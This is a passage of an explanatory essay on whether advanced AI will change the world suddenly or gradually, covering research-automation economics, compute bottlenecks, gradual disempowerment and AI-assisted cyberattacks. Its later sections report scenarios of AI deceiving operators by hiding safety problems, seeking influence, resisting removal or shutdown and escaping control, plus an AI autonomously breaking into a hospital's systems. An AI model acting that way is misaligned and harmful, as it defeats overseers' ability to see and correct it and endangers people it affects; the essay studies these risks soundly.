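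In November 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress in AI, the two restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and call advanced AI transformative. But they still think that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves.

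Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves between two groups. One believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies and, surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to adapt to them. They give the example of medicine, where the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his colleagues agree that trials take years, but they also ask how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers.

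This makes their position more realistic than an argument that relies only on red tape, but also less reassuring. They want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down, and they complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Governments and companies can remove obstacles too, particularly if they fear that a rival will do so first. A slow organisation can also lose its customers to a new one built around AI from the start. Many obstacles will survive this pressure, because competition can't speed up something like a side effect that takes five years to appear. But it is hard to predict how long the others will last, because that is partly a political choice.

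Kapoor and his colleagues do not conclude that AI is safe. They expect very capable models to be widely available, and want society to build many other kinds of defence along with giving AI the right aims. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly.

### What AI has done to software output

Software is a good test of the bottleneck argument because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

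Developers' recorded changes to code ("commits") rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The increase was 140% once developers added agents that write code under supervision, and 180% with agents that work alone. But the gains shrank at each later stage:

| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
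| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Sets of changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what belongs together and judge when a product is ready. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is a tighter bottleneck than the 0.5 in the worked example. If an elasticity that low held across the whole economy, automating 99% of tasks would raise output less than fivefold.

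The paper also examines four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but people don't download or rate new apps in the first three months after release any more than they used to. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

This is some of the best evidence for the gradual-change argument, because it shows a huge gain in one task turning into a modest gain in finished products. But bottlenecks may not explain all of the difference. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and a release today may contain more improvements than one in 2022. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Developers who chose to adopt AI may have been about to become busier anyway, although the researchers took several steps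 to rule this out.

The results also show the bottleneck loosening. Line-completion tools raised releases by about 10%, and the full set of tools raised them by 30%. Each generation of tools took over work further along the chain, from typing code to preparing whole sets of changes for review. Demirer and his colleagues say that future gains will depend on whether AI can write code that needs less checking or take over the later stages. The elasticity was measured while people did all the reviewing, so it can't be used to predict how long they will keep doing it.

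## Whether AI that does AI research could make progress sudden

An AI developer can use an improvement to its AI in its own research immediately, without first finding customers for it. If researchers find a way to run an AI on half as much computing power, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next improvement. Almost all of this research is done on computers, so it doesn't have to wait for factories to be rebuilt or clinical trials to finish. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal even while bottlenecks held back the rest of the economy.

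It would not speed up for long if improvements became harder to find faster than the workforce of AI copies grew.

### Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor

I. J. Good thought that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that whether this happens depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

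He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows if k is more than 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

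Yudkowsky then described three ways AI progress might go, depending on k. With k well below 1, each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one copy would. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which was roughly Hanson's position as Yudkowsky understood it. With k far above 1, an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and becomes vastly more capable without waiting for new chip factories.

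His case for the third possibility rests partly on evolution. The step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, so intelligence had apparently not become drastically harder to improve. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about how hard engineers will find it to improve software. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and proposed writing down formulas for them and testing the formulas against history. Economists have since begun to do this.

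### The condition for progress to speed up

The usual formula comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = R^a × A^(−b)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power, and R is research effort. The number a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The number b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

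As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of A then doubles the number of copies at work, so R rises in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = A^a × A^(−b) = A^(a − b)

Growth speeds up if a/b is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

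The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if a is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| Returns to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 10 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
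| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.9 months | 6 days | 2.7 years |

With returns of 0.7, AI still improves itself, but the tenth doubling takes more than 14 years. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. Even an endless series of doublings would then take only about nine years, so the formula gives infinite efficiency at that point, though real software would reach a ceiling first. Returns barely above 1 count as an explosion by definition, but people might not notice it for years. At 1.07, a thousandfold gain takes about eight years, compared with ten at returns of exactly 1.

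Progress could be sudden even without a self-sustaining explosion, because the returns determine whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it is going when AI takes over the research. If automation raised research effort a hundredfold overnight, every time in the table would be a hundred times shorter. Even with returns of 0.7, software would become 1,000 times as efficient in about six months, before progress petered out. If a were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gain would take about two years.

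The formula is also least reliable for jumps that large. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the formula sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to come after others.

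### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the productivity of the American economy as a whole. If AI software had similar returns, self-improvement would die out quickly.

Estimates for AI software are much higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill:

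| Estimate | Type of software | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
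| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several types | None | 1 to 4 |

Four of the six ranges run from below 1 to above it, so those estimates can't distinguish an explosion from a fizzle.

The highest central figure, 1.89, comes from measuring research effort by the number of papers on language processing. That count misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Those inputs together roughly tripled each year, and so did efficiency, which implies returns of about 0.96, roughly half the first estimate. This second estimate may be too low because it leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly.

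Tadepalli mainly looks at how quickly the computing power needed to run AI falls, since that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. The paper's central estimate is that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. But the estimates in the four sources behind the efficiency figure range from about 9% growth a year to more than threefold growth.

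The standard formula also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Radford. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to keep taking over research tasks it couldn't do before, as well as get cheaper, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress.

To estimate how fast this is happening, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. Better software accounts for only about half of this trend, and more computing power for the rest, but even the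 software half looks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns on this side at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this does not mean the chance of an explosion is 49%, because the ranges are rough and the data come from mismatched periods. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. Lowering the central estimate for efficiency by about 6% would also prevent an explosion in the model.

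Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how much each new AI model helps researchers build the next. They measure models' ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By their calculation, AI progress would keep speeding itself up if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

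The best available figure is lower, at about 9% a point. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and its engineers came to say that Claude made them four times as productive. Reaching 15% a point would have taken more than a ninefold gain, and even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably raised productivity more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress had not reached the threshold, but they do not rule out that it soon will.

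### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million AI copies with good ideas would still have to share the same chips. This is the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion, and Tadepalli's model does not include it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI already used about 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and only about 10% on final training runs.

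How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' work. If it is above 1, researchers could make up for running fewer experiments by designing each one better or by trying ideas on small models first. If it is below 1, adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing without more chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two are easy to substitute for each other.

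Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, high enough to make an explosion plausible. But AI models grew enormously over the decade, so a full-size experiment needed far more computing power by the end. When they counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that progress can't speed up without more experiments.

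Neither result is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers also had hardly any data on how companies divided their computing power between research and training, so they assumed that research always used a third as much as training. That amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it, but if raw computing power were the right thing to count, allowing for the size of models should have made no difference, and instead it reversed the result.

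Ho and Whitfill work through an intermediate case, with an elasticity of 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Adding AI researchers without adding chips then brings only a third of the usual benefit, so they divide every estimate of the returns by three. Their figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall well below 1.

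Even with a bottleneck, progress could speed up sharply for a time. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) applies a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under that assumption, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take 12 days. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on computing power and labour, progress could at most double in speed. Very low elasticities are hard to reconcile with history, because computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either computing power or labour becoming a hard limit. This historical argument is weaker for full-size experiments, since models have grown along with the supply of chips.

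Small experiments may also miss the best ideas. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. Consistent with this, research that Tadepalli cites accounts for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on model size.

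Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation: developers may have found ideas that suit ever larger models because they kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers might look for different ideas and find them. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that could help decide this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers.

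### Growth from more AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth in the whole economy, which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. Such growth wouldn't require AI to improve itself. Companies can't manufacture people, but they could build AI workers and use the proceeds to build more.

Their calculation starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match a brain. At 2023 prices, enough chips to run one AI worker at that speed cost about $15,000. If software used this computing power as efficiently as a brain uses its own, and the world invested 20% of its income, the economy in their model would grow by 30% a year with no further technological progress. Western countries have saved about 20% of their income in the past. The $15,000 covers only the chips, so a worker that also needed a body to lift things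 would cost more.

Erdil and Besiroglu then assess nine counterarguments and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. These include regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, trouble aligning AI with people's intentions, a slow pace of automation, and customers who prefer things made by people. Their main complaint is that objectors rarely calculate how much growth their bottleneck would still allow. Knowing that energy is finite, for example, doesn't tell us whether the economy could grow twofold or a thousandfold before running short of it. They take regulation more seriously. They think it could prevent explosive growth, but only if governments coordinated worldwide and kept doing so as AI became cheaper to train and more tempting to use.

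They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of the century. They advise against much confidence in that estimate because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The estimate gives reason to be less confident in a gradual transition, but it doesn't show that a sudden one is near, since decades of ordinary growth could come first.

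### How much research AI already does

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. People still supervised the research and development work.

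OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. AI's success also varies a lot with the type of work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the reports developers publish with new models show that AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solves complex debugging problems.

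Claude's share grew very quickly, but neither company's figure shows that an explosion will follow. One reason is that the share of tasks AI does doesn't measure how much faster research gets. In Tadepalli's model, with its central elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, fully automating 26% of tasks could make research at most 2.2 times as productive. That assumes AI does its share for free and all the staff move to the remaining tasks. Automating 90% would raise the maximum to about 370 times. Nearly all of the possible acceleration therefore depends on tasks that AI doesn't yet do, which may be the hardest to automate.

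Progress could also come in spurts if AI is good at improving some parts of AI development but not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training an AI takes two necessary steps and AI can greatly improve only one. If each step uses half of the computing power and AI reduces one step's use to almost none, the total falls by only about half. Some improvements are also limited in size, such as making fuller use of each chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, so abilities in mathematics and programming might improve quickly while others improve slowly.

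The companies' figures also don't show how much efficiency improves for a given amount of research effort and computing power, which the returns depend on. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or the chips for experiments ran out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing that goes to running coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This suggests the agents are very useful, but a chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time.

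People outside AI companies might not notice when progress starts to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill warn that developers might concentrate on automating their own research before automating much other work. In that case, AI could improve very quickly while national productivity and growth statistics still looked ordinary.

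## Whether a gradual transition would be safe

If AI progress never becomes sudden, because bottlenecks hold it back or new ideas get too hard to find, AI will take over people's work gradually, over decades. People who expect this often find it reassuring, and they have some good reasons.

A slow transition, unlike a takeoff that lasted a week, would give people time to make AI safer in the way they made air travel safer. Investigators studied each crash, engineers changed the next design, and regulators made the change compulsory. Similarly, if an AI system that schedules deliveries starts lying to its operators, the company can find out while the damage is small, and researchers can test a remedy before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a power grid. Legislators would have time to write laws and see how well they work, and security teams could use this year's AI to prepare for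 next year's attacks.

But aviation could improve this way because everyone can see a crash and airlines can ground their planes. A slow transition to advanced AI would be safe only if people could also see what was going wrong and still reverse it.

### Chances to stop along the way

Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular argument that people will have plenty of chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors point out that even a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive, at least until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was wiping them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he considered AI an existential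 risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues combine these ideas into the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after people have passed several checkpoints. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
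2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

They doubt that people could still use the checkpoints that come after someone builds a superintelligence. It might make money on financial markets, hack into weapons, and keep copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks might also depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause chaos.

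They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that an AI was about to become dangerous and agree not to build it. But new abilities have often surprised AI developers, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading AI companies paused.

A gradual transition makes some of the later checkpoints more useful. The objection to them depends on AI already being far better than people at hacking and persuasion. In a gradual transition, AI systems would spend years being only slightly better than people at both, and people would learn what to look for from the systems' clumsy attempts to resist control.

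However, gradual change also makes it harder to tell when to stop and reassess. The economy will not become fully automated on any particular day. When machines do 60% of the work, nobody has an obvious reason to stop before 61%, and every step makes it more expensive to go back. The argument's conclusion is also only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, which is much weaker than the claim that they will.

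### Systems that succeed by the wrong measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways a slow AI takeoff could go wrong. He expected a takeoff of this kind, and rejected the usual picture of an AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

The first is that AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Developers train an AI by rewarding results they can score, and the score never quite matches what they want. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives the example of training an AI to maximise positive feedback from its operator. If that AI runs a factory, it can earn good feedback by fixing a safety problem or by hiding it from the operator. A weak AI would usually get caught hiding the problem, so fixing it would earn better feedback, but a more capable one might find hiding it easier.

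In Clarke's summary of the scenario, the world looks great at first, and most people are much richer than today. The danger is that the figures people watch would keep improving even after those figures had stopped reflecting what people care about, so there would be no visible crash to prompt an investigation.

Second, some AI systems might try to expand their own influence. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence could score well by behaving as intended while people could still correct it. Christiano compares this to competitive economies and ecosystems, where whatever spreads best tends to become common. Such systems could come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns, so a slow takeoff could still end abruptly.

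By the time people wanted to reverse a gradual transition to AI, it might be too late. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. In his scenario, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system opposed to reversing the change. The AI systems could stop anyone who tried to remove them, and people would have no other way to get the work done.

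One crux is whether AI would be much worse in this respect than existing institutions. Schools teach to the test and companies chase quarterly profits, but people notice some of the damage and change the targets. The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that Christiano's first scenario assumes the gap between easily measured goals and other goals is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. The post expresses doubt that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but treats none of its three objections as decisive.

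Today's language models partly support the doubters. People can ask a model for something they cannot measure, such as a tactful letter, and often get it. But developers still rely heavily on ratings and tests to train these models, and raters can penalise only the faults they notice. As AI takes on work that is harder to check, people will miss more of its faults.

### When nobody needs people's work

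*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power without any AI having to deceive anyone or seize control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because these systems need people to run.

Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the army reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

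AI could weaken each of these ties:

- **The economy:** A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which gives employers another reason to use AI. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what workers want.
- **The state:** A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil money. AI police and soldiers would also be less likely than people to refuse an order.
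- **Culture:** AI systems can write, recommend and spread ideas, and keep people company. A harmful ideology could then survive without healthy human followers.

Each loss makes the others harder to stop. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If this weakens the rules, the companies can replace more people.

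Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they cannot afford to live because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread automation leaves displaced workers unable to pay for basic needs. Cannell expected a slow displacement much like this.

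The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway is a partial counterexample because it found a great deal of oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter a lot. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since most no longer work yet have incomes and considerable political influence. However, they depend on younger people who expect to be old one day, and AI systems would have no such reason to support people.

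In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out how societies respond to change. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. He expects people to organise, resist and change course, because they will react to what they think AI is doing to them. His example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail.

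This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but it's a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that those who resist will tend to lose out to those who don't. Jedlička doesn't find the alternative reassuring either, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

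Another objection is that if every AI faithfully served its owner, people could ask their AIs to warn them and bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates for this purpose. But faithful assistants don't necessarily prevent a race to automate. Each company may do better by automating, whatever its rivals do, even if all their owners would prefer that nobody had automated so much.

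### Whether trade would protect people's wages

Some people expect comparative advantage to keep everyone in work. According to this principle, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much of one thing each has to give up to make another.

The principle is correct, as an invented example shows. In a day, a machine can write 100 reports or grow 20 meals, while a worker can write one report or grow 10 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every meal it grows, while the worker gives up only a tenth of a report. The worker and the machine's owner therefore both gain if the worker farms, the machine writes, and they trade each report for half a meal. The worker gets a report for half a meal instead of giving up 10 meals to write one, and the owner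 gets half a meal per report instead of the fifth of a meal the machine could have grown in the same time.

Now suppose that the worker has to rent a plot of land to farm, and needs the equivalent of five meals a day to live on. Before the machine arrives, rent is four meals a day, so the worker has six left. But the same plot could hold solar panels to power a machine. The machine's reports are worth 50 meals a day. If the hardware costs 41, its owner can offer up to nine for the land, and the worker has to match that offer:

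| Meals a day | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Food the worker grows | 10 | 10 |
| Rent | 4 | 9 |
| Left for the worker | 6 | 1 |
| Needed to live | 5 | 5 |

The worker still has a comparative advantage in farming and still gains from trade, since farming earns one meal a day and writing reports would earn only half a meal. But one meal a day is not enough to live on, so the gains from trade that comparative advantage guarantees can still leave a worker without a living wage.

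The example keeps prices fixed, but in reality food would become more expensive as farmland disappeared, which would help farmers. Hungry people without money would not push the price up, though, so it would rise only as far as people with money were willing to pay. Machines are also far from competing with farms for most of the world's land, so this danger would come at a late stage of automation.

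Wages could fall much earlier in jobs that AI does as well as people. While AI is scarce, its owners may use it only for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But once there are enough chips, no employer has to pay a person more than the cost of running an AI that does the same job. By the earlier estimate, the chip and electricity for one AI copy cost about 80 cents an hour.

### Ownership, taxes and political control

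A worker who owns the plot, however, pays no rent and keeps all 10 meals. If the cost of hardware falls from 41 meals a day to 30, the machine's owner can offer 20 for the land, and the worker can live well without working, whereas a tenant would be ruined. So people who owned enough land, shares or computing power could do well even after their wages had collapsed.

But most people own little, and ownership may not be secure. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. Property rights also protect owners only while someone enforces them.

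Governments could instead tax AI companies and share out the money. This would address the problem of wages directly, but people would then depend on the state for income, and the state could threaten to cut them off. The state would also need its citizens less than it does today, because more of its revenue would come from AI companies.

A third reply is that governments could use law to reserve land and electricity for people, limit what AI systems may own, or require that people rather than AI systems make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect most of them to be stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries with strict rules may fall behind those without them. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

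That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the replies would fail. A slow transition would give people time to spread ownership and write protections into law while employers and governments still needed them. However, people may not feel much urgency when they have the most power to demand protection, because their wages could still be rising. In a simplified model presented by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

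### Sudden damage on a smooth path

Steady overall progress can also hide abrupt local changes. An economy can grow by 2.5% in a year when one occupation disappears, because most people work in other jobs. The change would still be sudden for people in a town that depended on that occupation.

Abilities can also jump, because a modest improvement at each step of a long task can turn a system that almost never succeeds into one that usually does. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the attack 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%.

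The UK's AI Security Institute recently found a jump of this kind in its tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the institute's hardest simulated network. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The test also did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

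People are already using weaker AI to attack real organisations. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combine cheap AI models with software that security teams designed to test their own defences. The software searches thoroughly, learns from its failures and costs little to run.

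The attacks have knocked services offline and given intruders access to computer systems. In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, an analyst describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and told the AI to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the AI had found and exploited a weakness.

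The British government also suspects that AI was used in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. But payments continued as normal, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It also reports that the government had not said which AI tools the attackers used.

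None of this required an intelligence explosion, but it is very far from an existential catastrophe. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and said good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

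This finding supports the hope that people can defend themselves against AI that improves gradually. It also shows that having a remedy isn't enough, because many organisations had not fixed these weaknesses despite knowing how to for years. The finding covers only the attacks the NCSC had seen. The AI Security Institute's test network had no deliberately planted way in, and may have been more secure than many real networks.

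Defenders may also be slower than attackers to benefit from AI. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says the main obstacle is often organisational politics rather than technology. A hospital also has to be sure that an automatic repair won't shut down its computers, whereas an attacker can let an AI experiment on them. Chismon's colleague Peter Haigh now advises organisations to find and fix weaknesses within hours, so even a transition that takes decades can leave some people very little time to respond.

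## The claim that dangerous AI is too far off to matter

It hardly matters today whether dangerous AI would arrive suddenly or gradually if it is still a century away. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference that killer robots might exist in the far future. But he said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

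Ng's comparison of dangerous AI to overcrowding on Mars is compatible with the danger becoming real. People who settled Mars and kept having children might eventually run out of room. But nobody has set foot there yet, so any plan to relieve the crowding would be guesswork. Ng has largely kept this view, and in 2025 he was still calling AGI overhyped.

His comparison works only if dangerous AI is also very far off. Whether a distant danger can wait is a separate question.

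### Reasons to expect a long wait

AI researchers have often predicted advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He was roughly right about computers' ability to read scans, but they did not replace radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a recent interview in which he explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "never talked to people" and only read scans.

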